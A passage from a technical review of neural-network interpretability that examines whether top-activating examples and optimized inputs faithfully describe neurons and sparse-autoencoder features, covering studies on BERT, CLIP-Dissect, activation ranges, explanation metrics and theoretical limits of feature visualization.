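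Only a global concept justifies a label for every corpus, but a list of top sentences looks much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the researchers divided each corpus into five activation bands for each neuron and counted how often each of 915 common words and word pieces occurred in each band. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. The frequency did so in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. This is still far more than chance would produce in four independent corpora, so BERT does have some global directions. Many of the words involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading ten sentences about songs would hardly notice.

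### Several corpora, or a broader one

A defender of natural examples can reply that each list was accurate for its own corpus, and that which inputs count as ordinary depends on how the model is used. If a company uses BERT only to sort questions from Quora, the Quora examples are the relevant ones, and neuron 221's response to dates in encyclopedia articles hardly matters. The objection is more serious for a general-purpose model, whose users may supply almost any kind of text.

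Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating each analysis on several datasets. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, instead used one varied corpus, The Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. They studied neurons that promote a particular next word, such as "only" or "number", and for each neuron kept the 20 texts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. All 50 of the sets whose sources they report drew on at least two parts of The Pile, and 46 drew on three or more. They argue that a pattern across such different texts means more than a pattern within one corpus, and they expect neurons tied to a single word to behave more consistently than most. But they did not rank the texts in each part of The Pile separately, and they concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

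The BERT data suggest that this is a serious limitation. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations from one corpus with its top ten from another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. In those cases, a top-ten list from the merged corpora would have contained sentences from only one of them. A broad corpus is more likely to include whatever activates a neuron most, but a single ranking can hide other meanings of the neuron that separate rankings for each corpus reveal.

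*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the top examples of an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, across two datasets. The feature seemed to signal hallucination, in which a model states something its source documents do not support. Its top examples fitted the same description in a dataset built to study hallucination and in the SAE's own training corpus. Given only this description, GPT-5 predicted the feature's activation on 24 new cases from the hallucination dataset, 16 of them spread across the range of activation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. This feature passed a test that neuron 221 failed, but it is one feature, and the researchers had selected it for its connection with hallucination.

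Stored examples can also omit inputs that activate a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) inserted candidate words into short templates and measured how features in a language model responded. One feature responded to expressions of location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. None of these expressions appeared among the feature's examples on Neuronpedia, a public website where many researchers look up SAE features. They may well occur in the underlying corpus, but someone relying on the displayed examples would not have known that they activate the feature.

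### Random directions and SAE features

In the BERT experiment, annotators also found a pattern for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. This was about as often as for single neurons, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful part of the network. Anyone who claims that a set of units is especially interpretable needs to compare it with random directions.

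SAE features should pass this test more easily, since researchers train SAEs to find meaningful directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions they had restricted in what they could learn. For each of 200 features, a language model wrote a description from up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the description to judge which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of those texts did, at varying strengths, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

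An ordinary SAE scored 0.90, and one whose output directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.88. A stricter version is more like the BERT control, because it fixed at random the weights that determine which texts activate a feature. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The trained SAE features clearly did better than these random ones, whereas the BERT neurons did not clearly do better than their control. However, the SAE test is harder, because it requires predicting activations on new texts rather than finding a pattern in ten sentences. The 0.88 under the milder restriction shows that a high score is still weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

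Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that kept the trained model but gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred. Much of a feature's apparent meaning can therefore come from regularities in the text, which even an untrained network passes on.

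The features did differ in complexity. Those from randomized models tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained models, the top examples of features in later layers contained a wider variety of activating words. Top examples that share a meaning but few words are therefore better evidence that a model has learned something than top examples that all contain the same word, which could also come from a randomized model.

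## The case for describing the whole range of activation

The third view holds that top inputs are a good source of ideas about a unit, but that a researcher has to judge the resulting description on all inputs. Researchers select both optimized inputs and natural examples by activation, then use them to explain activation. This sample leaves out inputs that activate the unit moderately or not at all, so it cannot show whether the description holds for them.

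The bias is harmless if a unit responds to the same thing throughout its range, only more weakly lower down, as the curve detector 3b:379 largely does. But it does a lot of harm for the invented unit that activates on 50 images of snow and 2,500 of dogs. The standard tools for vision models were poorly suited to finding out how many real units are like that. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 to label neurons automatically, counts a neuron as active only where its activation is in the top 0.5%. Later methods mostly kept that cut-off.

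### Just below the top

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built a method that labels a neuron from its top images, then checked how far down the activation range the labels still fit. (Like many researchers in this area, they call a channel a neuron.) The method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. It searches a list of 20,000 common English words for the one that best matches the neuron's top images without also matching the top images of the other neurons in the layer. Only the 100 images that activate a neuron most affect its label.

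For the check, they took the neurons with the clearest labels in two networks, one trained to recognize scenes and the other on ImageNet. They drew images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations. The labels tended to fit the images from the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed something quite different and only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colors still fit at lower activations than labels for objects did.

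Oikarinen and Weng judged the fit by eye, and it would probably have been worse for a neuron with a less clear label. But they point out that their data contain few images of any one object, which makes the result less damaging than it looks. Each class makes up only 50 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 0.1%. Even for a perfect detector of one dog breed, pictures of that breed would fill only the top 0.1%, and the rest of the top 5% would have to show other things, perhaps with activations close to zero. A percentile gives only an image's rank, so to find out what a neuron responds to at half its usual maximum, a researcher has to divide the range by activation instead.

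### A description for each range

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, did this for neurons in several image classifiers. Their method needs a dataset in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as a color, an object or a type of scene. It then works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and enlarge the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image, so that each pixel has an activation.
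2. Collect all the activations that are not zero and divide them into five groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that puts activations with similar values together. Some groups can contain far more activations than others. The smallest and largest activations in a group are the limits of a range.
3. For each range, mark the pixels in every image whose activation falls within it.
4. Search for the logical formula that best matches the marked pixels. A formula joins up to three concepts with OR, AND or AND NOT.

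The match is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over the whole dataset:

IoU = pixels that are in the range and fit the formula / pixels that are in the range or fit the formula

An IoU of 1 means that the neuron is in that range exactly where the formula applies. The method produces five formulas per neuron. With a single range, the top 0.5%, it reduces to an earlier method by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas. Their search took more than an hour per neuron, so repeating it five times would have been impractical. La Rosa and colleagues first compute an optimistic estimate of each formula's score, and calculate the true score only if the estimate is high enough that the formula could be the best. The estimate is never too low, so this step cannot discard the best candidate. It cut the search to under two minutes.

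In a network that recognizes scenes, the formulas often changed across the activation range. One neuron responded to streets, in more specific settings as its activation rose. Across neurons, mid-range activations tended to occur on things like buildings and sky, often around the object that produced the highest activations. For such neurons, a label from the top images is too narrow but on the right subject. Another neuron had a formula about windmills in one range, closets in a second and amusement parks in a third, and a label from the top images could not have suggested the subjects of the other two ranges.

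La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgments are subjective. Part of the increase also comes from the counting method, since five formulas offer more chances to find an unrelated concept than one does.

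The formulas also fit loosely. In the highest range, on average, only 22% of activations fell on pixels that matched the formula, and the average IoU was 0.09. Two poorly fitting formulas can differ even when the neuron's behavior hasn't changed. The choice of cut-off clearly affects the labels, though. When the researchers applied the older method to 100 neurons and gradually lowered the cut-off from the top 0.5% to the top half, colors became more common in the formulas and objects less common.

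### What mid-range images can reveal

Intermediate activations can be useful even when a unit's purpose is known. The images that activate a class output most usually show the class it is meant to detect. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) showed that such an output can also respond to something else that those images do not reveal.

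Researchers trained a small network to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background. In 40% of the training images, every square was on the left, every oval in the middle and every heart on the right. In the rest, the shapes could be anywhere, so position alone predicted the shape correctly in about 60% of all the images. When the researchers ranked images by the network's score for "square", the top six were all large squares, with no tendency to be on the left. Of six images near the point where the score changes from positive to negative, three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Position had little effect on which squares scored highest, but being on the left seems to have moved some ovals and hearts up toward the middle of the ranking.

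Six images are a very small sample, so the tests on photographs matter more. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 1% of the training images show blond men, and a network that learns to recognize blond hair from them also learns to rely on signs of gender. O'Mahony and colleagues kept only the images with scores near zero, removed those that seemed mislabeled, and grouped the rest by their activations in the layer before the output. One group showed hair between brown and blond, and another had poor lighting or other oddities. The third exposed the network's reliance on signs of gender, since it showed blond people with short hair or other features that people associate with men.

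The researchers then retrained the last layer of the network on a balanced selection from these groups. Accuracy on the group that the network handled worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On Waterbirds, a dataset that usually shows water birds against water and land birds against land, the worst group's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, and average accuracy fell by less than one point. An earlier method called GEORGE also groups images by their activations, but it uses the whole dataset. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 53.7% on the first dataset and 76.2% on Waterbirds, which suggests that much of the improvement came from selecting the middle of the range.

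All of this concerns class outputs. A class score near zero, in the middle of the range, means the classification is uncertain, so images with such scores are hard cases almost by definition. Neurons in hidden layers have no equivalent point in their range, and O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden layers to future work.

### Scoring a description on all inputs

If a description has to hold across the whole range, researchers also need a way to measure how well it does. Most studies have shown people a neuron's top images together with a description and asked whether the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. Let aᵢ be the neuron's activation on image i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the description applies to that image and 0 if it does not. Let B(aᵢ) be 1 if the activation counts as high, for instance because it is among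 the top 50, and 0 otherwise. Then

recall = Σ B(aᵢ) cᵢ / Σ B(aᵢ)

Recall is the share of high-activation images to which the description applies, if the description is taken as the prediction and the neuron's activation as the truth. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept call the same fraction precision. Images with lower activations don't affect this fraction, whatever they show.

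Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measures that use every image, and their first choice is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

correlation = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐ σ꜀)

Here n is the number of images, μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. An image raises the correlation if the description applies and the activation is above average, or if the description does not apply and the activation is below average. It lowers the correlation in the other two cases, so a description scores lower for missing strong responses and for predicting strong responses that do not occur.

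For the snow and dog unit, the average activation is 0.21 and the standard deviation is about 0.925. The description "snow" applies to one image in a thousand, which gives c an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0316. The average of a times c is 0.01, so the correlation is

(0.01 − 0.21 × 0.001) / (0.925 × 0.0316) ≈ 0.33

The same calculation works for other descriptions. The last row of the table shows the result for "weather", assuming it applies to the 50 images of snow and to 5,000 images of rain, fog and clear skies that don't activate the unit.

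| Description | Recall on the top 50 images | Correlation over all 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0.33 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0.94 |
| Snow or dogs | 1 | 0.98 |
| Weather | 1 | −0.04 |

"Weather" gets a perfect recall score although it is wrong about 5,000 images, and "dogs", which account for nearly all of the unit's activity, gets zero. Correlation ranks the best description first, but it gives little weight to rare responses. "Dogs" scores 0.94 even though it leaves out the unit's strongest response, which is very rare. Someone who cares about rare, strong responses, perhaps because they signal something dangerous, would need to look at the top images as well.

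Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging descriptions known to be good. In one test they randomly deleted half of the labels marking where the concept was present, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the other they added as many false labels as there were true ones, which imitates a description that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. With neurons from vision and language models, recall fell for 98.7% of neurons in the first test and for none in the second. Correlation fell for more than 99% in both. Only four other measures passed, including IoU.

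Most of the failures involved rare concepts. When a concept appears in few images, a few more errors among the thousands of images without it barely change a measure such as plain accuracy. Computing the correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs, a popular compromise, also did badly. It detected the false labels for only about 60% of neurons, because correlation behaves much like recall on a sample with so many top inputs.

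The researchers also tested each measure on units whose meaning they already knew, such as class outputs, by checking whether it scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation averaged 0.88 and recall 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

### The crowdsourced study

The drawback of correlation is that someone has to judge, for each image, whether the description applies. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated that having three people rate every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron.

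Rating a random sample is cheaper, but it fails for rare concepts. Ninety random images from the invented dataset would contain no snow at all 91% of the time, and nobody could then estimate a correlation for "snow". The researchers turned to importance sampling, which selects the most informative images more often and corrects for doing so. They chose each image x with a probability q(x) that follows

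q(x) ∝ | ã(x) c̃(x) + 0.001 |

where ã(x) is the activation in standard deviations from its average, and c̃(x) is the same for a rough guess at whether the description applies. The guess comes from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The small constant keeps almost any image from having no chance of selection. If this rule makes an image 20 times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample, its rating counts for one twentieth as much. In trials, the method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling for the same accuracy.

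A second problem was that the raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If one such rater checked all 50,000 images for "snow", they would report it falsely about 6,500 times and correctly 44 times. The researchers therefore started with SigLIP's estimate of the probability that an image fits the description and used Bayes' rule to update it after each rating. This made the ratings about five times more efficient. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720, or 72 cents per description.

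The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of a convolutional network and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. For each neuron, raters judged descriptions produced by five automatic methods, with two people rating each of 90 images.

| Method | How it arrives at a description | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to activations over the whole range | 0.195 |
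| CLIP-Dissect | Matches words to the top 100 images | 0.160 |
| MAIA | Lets a language model inspect top images and run its own tests | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Finds the class whose images the neuron best separates from the others | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the top images | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations beat the runner-up by 0.035, or about 22%. It also had the highest average in both networks, though by smaller margins, when the researchers left SigLIP out of the step that combined the ratings. In the transformer, it scored 0.151 against 0.123 for CLIP-Dissect, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016.

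Oikarinen and colleagues, two of whom invented Linear Explanations, think it won because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the entire range of activations. This is a guess, and the methods differ in many other ways. For example, Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its concepts, and the study also used SigLIP to choose its images. INVERT also uses the whole dataset to pick a class, but it did no better than methods that concentrate on top images. CLIP-Dissect came second using 100 images per neuron.

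Covering more of the range does not automatically improve a description. In an automated round that the researchers used to choose methods for the study, the five-range formulas of La Rosa and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.151 in the convolutional network, compared with 0.140 for a formula fitted only to the highest activations. The researchers suspect that the list of concepts was the problem, because it lacked the animal species that many ImageNet neurons respond to.

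All five scores are low. A correlation of 0.195 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably explain some of the shortfall, but in these networks even a short description from the study's best method evidently leaves most of a neuron's behavior on ordinary images unexplained.

### Are weak activations worth describing?

A defender of top inputs can reply that much of this unexplained behavior does not need to be explained. A neuron has to output some number for every input, so its weak activations may be noise. Or they may reflect something real but affect later layers so little that a description can safely ignore them. In either case, a low correlation over all inputs would be no reason to reject a label that fits the strongest responses.

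Some evidence supports the first possibility. In the weakest of their five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues mostly obtained vague formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred for different neurons. Untrained networks produced such formulas in every range, so the search apparently falls back on them when activations are random. In a second network, whose layer can output negative numbers, they were most common in the middle range instead. The activations in both ranges are close to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also allow that the neuron may have learned to ignore whatever appears in those places.

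Oikarinen and Weng also have a result that favors top images. For class outputs, where the correct label is known, CLIP-Dissect chose the right one out of 1,000 in 95% of cases. When they replaced its scoring rule with the cosine similarity between a unit's activations and CLIP's scores over all images, the figure dropped to 15.9%. They suspect that this rule gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. But cosine similarity, unlike correlation, does not subtract the averages first, and correlation later did best on units with known meanings. The drop may therefore come from combining cosine similarity with raw CLIP scores, rather than from using all images.

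Researchers can test the second possibility, that weak activations have little influence, by removing them. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction. If the network used only its highest activations, masking the others would never change its prediction.

| Masked activations | Neurons with a fallback formula in this range | Predictions that changed |
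|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 93% | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | – | 12.9% |

Masking ranges 2, 3 or 4 changed almost as many predictions as masking the strongest range, so the highest activations aren't the only ones that matter downstream in this network. The activations in ranges 3 and 4 can't be dismissed as noise either, because nearly all the neurons had a specific formula there, even if the formulas fitted loosely.

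The weakest range is harder to interpret. Masking it changed nearly 10% of predictions, although 93% of neurons had only a fallback formula. These changes do not prove that weak activations mean anything, because noise that reaches the output can also change a close prediction. The test also does not record whether the predictions became worse, as they should if the masked activations had carried useful information.

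The defender can also point out that some ranges probably contain far more activations than others. La Rosa and colleagues do not report how many neurons or activations they masked at once, but weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones. Masking the top 0.5% alone changed almost as many predictions as masking all of range 5, so one strong activation very likely matters more than one weak one, as in the invented unit. Masking the same number of activations from every range, and comparing the results with random masks of that size, would show how large the difference is for real neurons.

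## How much a maximum can reveal about a function

La Rosa and colleagues measured what neurons do in their lower ranges. Someone who had seen only the extremes would have had to infer it, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined whether anyone can do so reliably.

They treat a unit as a mathematical function f. Its input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the color values of an image's pixels, and they scale its activation f(x) to lie between 0 and 1 as well. The viewer receives four things:

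- xₘᵢₙ, an input that activates the unit least
- xₘₐₓ, an input that activates the unit most
- m, the activation at xₘᵢₙ
- M, the activation at xₘₐₓ

This is more than a researcher usually has, since gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and many studies never look for the minimum. The viewer then uses some rule to turn the four items into a prediction D(x) for every possible input. Any rule is allowed, including a person's judgment. Geirhos and colleagues consider three goals, from the hardest to the easiest:

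1. Exact prediction: D(x) equals f(x) for every input.
2. Approximate prediction: D(x) is within some small error of f(x) for every input.
3. Nearer extreme: D(x) correctly indicates, for every input, whether f(x) is closer to M or to m.

### Two units with the same extremes

A very simple case shows the difficulty. Take two units whose input is a pair of numbers (x, y), each between 0 and 1:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

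g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both f and g have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so the viewer receives the same four items for f as for g. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Any prediction the viewer makes for that input will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the units. The viewer can't meet even the easiest goal, because 0.9 is nearer the maximum and 0.1 is nearer the minimum.

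The same thing happens with images. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values and all its weights are positive, an all-white image activates it most and an all-black one least. A viewer cannot tell from these two images whether the unit weighs all the pixels equally or depends almost entirely on one corner.

This is consistent with Erhan and colleagues' finding that the optimized input of a first-layer unit was proportional to its weights, because they held the overall size of the input fixed. A penalty on large values has a similar effect. Maximizing 0.9x + 0.1y − ½(x² + y²) gives the input (0.9, 0.1), while the same penalty gives (0.1, 0.9) for the other unit, 0.1x + 0.9y. The weights can therefore be read from the penalized inputs, but not from the true maxima. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make weighted sums predictable. A penalty helps less with more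 complicated units, since two of them can agree near the penalized optimum and differ everywhere else.

The paper's proof for weighted sums of two numbers uses functions with extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The proof also states that a function with its minimum at (0, 0) can always be recovered, but f and g are counterexamples. The problem therefore affects more weighted sums than the paper claims.

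### The theorems

Some prediction is always possible. Proposition 1 in the paper points out that a viewer who guesses halfway between the extremes, whatever the input, can never be wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (m + M)/2| ≤ (M − m)/2 for every x

Theorem 1 states that no rule can guarantee anything better, even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a certain class of functions, such as those a neural network can compute. For every rule D and every function f in the class, the class contains a function f′ that has the same four items as f and satisfies

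|f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (M − m)/2 for at least one x

The proof needs only two functions of a single number. Suppose that the minimum is 0, at x = 0, and the maximum is 1, at x = 1. A late-rising function stays at 0 until x = ½ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. An early-rising function climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = ½ and stays there. At x = ½ the late riser is 0 and the early riser is 1, so any prediction is at least ½ away from one of them. (Both functions are flat in places, which means that many inputs tie for the minimum or the maximum. A very slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the argument.)

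Both functions consist of straight pieces and never fall as x increases, so knowing that a unit has these properties does not help the viewer tell them apart. A large enough neural network can compute either function exactly. Each function also fits some set of training data better than any other function does, so knowing that the network was trained to fit data as well as possible does not help either.

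Theorem 2 covers the easiest goal. For every rule D and every nonconstant f in the class, the class contains a function f′ with the same four items, and the rule names the wrong extreme for at least one input. The late and early risers also prove this, since at x = ½ one is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

The results for the different classes are as follows.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its activation? | Can the viewer name the nearer extreme? |
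|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No, but the proven error is a quarter of the range instead of half | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
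| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The viewer can be certain only about functions so simple that two points determine them.

### From the worst case to trained units

With steeper functions, the rule fails on almost every input, not just the one that each theorem guarantees. For example, one unit could stay at 0 except very close to xₘₐₓ, while another stays at 1 except very close to xₘᵢₙ. Their extremes are identical, but on nearly every input the first is inactive and the second responds strongly.

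The theorems prove that a unit's optimized inputs are not guaranteed to describe its ordinary behavior. For any unit, there could be another with the same optimized inputs whose ordinary behavior those inputs misrepresent. But the theorems don't show that training tends to produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn but leaving open how often that happens, because it depends on which functions training favors.

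They also discuss why people who see optimized images can predict some units' responses better than chance. They argue that a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit those units but would then fail on others, with no way to know in advance which kind of unit one is looking at. This is correct across all possible functions, but trained units are not a random draw from them. The same reasoning would prove that nobody can learn to classify new photographs from old ones, since some function always fits all the old ones and gets a new one wrong. Learning works anyway because real patterns are much more regular than arbitrary functions. For example, the response of the curve detector 3b:379 fades smoothly as a curve departs from the optimized one. Experiments are needed to find out how many units behave this way.

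Unlike the viewer in the theorems, a researcher can also run the unit on ordinary inputs. If a description correctly predicts the unit's response to each of 100 randomly chosen ordinary inputs, the researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3% of inputs of that kind. This requires no assumption about the function. The test can miss failures on rare inputs, but it shows how well the description fits ordinary behavior, which the extremes alone cannot show.

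Judging whether a unit's activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum can also be a poor test of what someone has learned about the unit. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimized on a model of the human brain to excite the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces. In the model, the image activated that area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. If the minimum is around zero, the activation for the face photograph is nearer the minimum than the maximum, and the same is presumably true of most other photographs. A viewer who didn't know that the area responds to faces could answer "nearer the minimum" for all of them and almost always be right. That viewer would score at least as well as someone who had correctly inferred the response to faces from the optimized image.

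### What further knowledge would add

#### Smoothness

Suppose the viewer knows that a unit has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that if no number in the input changes by more than t, the activation changes by at most L × t. The viewer can then conclude that every input within a distance of (M − m)/(2L) from the optimized input has an activation closer to the maximum M than to m.

For images, this region can be tiny. Suppose a unit's activation has a range of 1, and changing each pixel by 0.02 can take it from its minimum to its maximum. Then L is at least 50, and the guarantee covers only images that differ from the optimized one by less than 0.01 in every pixel. No ordinary photograph is likely to be that close. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing L does not help outside such neighborhoods if the unit could get from m to M within half the distance between xₘᵢₙ and xₘₐₓ.

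Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary networks can be very steep. Networks trained to resist them are usually smoother. Geirhos and colleagues found that in one such network, a version of the image classifier ResNet-50, optimized and natural images produced more similar activations than in the standard version. For some units, a natural image produced a slightly higher activation than the optimized one.

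#### Several examples

Each additional input with a known activation fixes the function at one more point. A viewer who also knew the activation at (1, 0) could work out both weights and so tell the two weighted sums above apart. Determining a weighted sum of d numbers plus a constant takes d + 1 well-chosen examples. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a viewer who knew nothing else would need 150,529 examples to determine even a unit this simple. For less restricted functions, no finite number of examples is enough. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even quite close to those peaks.

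The limit therefore applies to natural examples too. A list of top examples also shows that every other image in the dataset activates the unit no more than the last one on the list. This caps the activations of the other images but does not rank them. The invented unit that gives 10 for snow and 4 for dogs would have the same top images if it gave 0 for dogs.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with choosing natural examples by a cut-off. Strong activations are usually rarer than slightly weaker ones, so most of the images above a cut-off are only just above it. For instance, if the number of images halves with each step up in activation, half of the images above the cut-off lie within one step of it. Moving the cut-off slightly can therefore replace many of the examples and make the unit appear to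 mean something else.

They propose describing a unit by a probability distribution over all natural images, in which images that activate it more are more likely:

q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common an image is to begin with, s(x) is the unit's activation, β controls how strongly the distribution favors high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution contains far more information than a maximum does. Taking logarithms gives

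s(x) = [log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z] / β

so anyone who knew p, q and β exactly could recover the activation of every natural image, up to a constant. A cut-off reveals only which images are above it. But in practice a viewer sees a few images drawn from q, and a few images leave the function nearly as undetermined as a few top examples would.

#### Architecture

Knowing that a unit is part of a neural network does not by itself narrow down what it computes, because networks can compute nearly any function. The network's weights determine the unit's function completely, but they are hard to understand. *Curve Circuits* interprets them for one family of neurons. As an intermediate solution, Geirhos and colleagues suggest designing networks whose units compute simpler functions, for instance ones closer to linear.

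To look for evidence that this would help, they studied 84 units in InceptionV1 for which other researchers had already measured how well people could interpret them. Starting from each unit's 20 top photographs, they ran gradient ascent for 512 steps and recorded how sharply the gradient turned between steps. The gradient of a perfectly linear unit would not turn at all. Units whose gradient turned less at the very start were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and the distance of the whole path from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They regard the evidence as preliminary.

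### Do optimized images take the same path through a network?

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images mislead while its behavior on natural images hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether optimized images mislead in an unaltered network, the standard InceptionV1. They reasoned that if an optimized image explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

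They used class outputs, since the correct meaning of these units is known, and chose ten classes at random. For each class they made ten optimized images with the method of Olah and colleagues, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly. At each layer they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same parts of the layer respond most strongly to both. They then put the result on a scale set by natural images:

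score = (v − b) / (w − b)

In this formula, v is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, w is the average between two photographs of the same class, and b is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means an optimized cat resembles a photographed cat as much as two photographed cats resemble each other. A score of 0 means the optimized cat resembles a photographed cat no more than a photographed airplane does.

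The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The researchers also checked whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, using photographs from classes the network had never learned. Photographs from the same unfamiliar class still resembled each other much more than the optimized images resembled photographs of their own class, except in the last few layers. That degree of unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the low scores.

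The scale makes some of the early scores hard to interpret. In a layer that barely distinguishes cats from airplanes, w and b are almost equal, so a tiny difference in correlation can change the score a lot. The researchers left out layers where w and b differed by less than 0.01, but a score of 0 in a layer just above that cutoff could still reflect a small difference in the activations.

Whether different early processing matters depends on what the optimized image is meant to explain. A drawing and a photograph of a cat have different edges and textures, and a network that recognizes both must at some point stop distinguishing between them. If the two produce the same activations in the layer just before a unit, the unit performs the same computation on both, and the drawing is a fair example of what it responds to. Agreement in the late layers could be enough to name the unit, but it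 isn't enough to explain how the network gets from pixels to "cat", because the optimized image may reach the same output by a different route. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they expect agreement in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The mismatch extends well into the middle of the network.

The agreement in the last layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because optimization partly guarantees it. A class output is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so an image that greatly raises the output must raise some of the activations with large weights.

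An image optimized to activate a class unit strongly does not always produce the same internal activations as photographs of that class. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimized images for five dog breeds in ResNet-50 and plotted the activations in its second-to-last layer on a two-dimensional map. Photographs formed five separate clusters, one per breed. The images made with the method of Olah and colleagues all fell at a single point, away from every photograph. Such maps can distort distances, but the network's classifications support the finding. ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% of the images optimized for a class to that class, and the figure ranged from 15.5% to 60.1% in four other networks. This can happen because optimizing the raw score for one class can raise another class's score even more. ResNet-50 almost always correctly classified the images that Görgün and colleagues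 made by matching the activations of real photographs.

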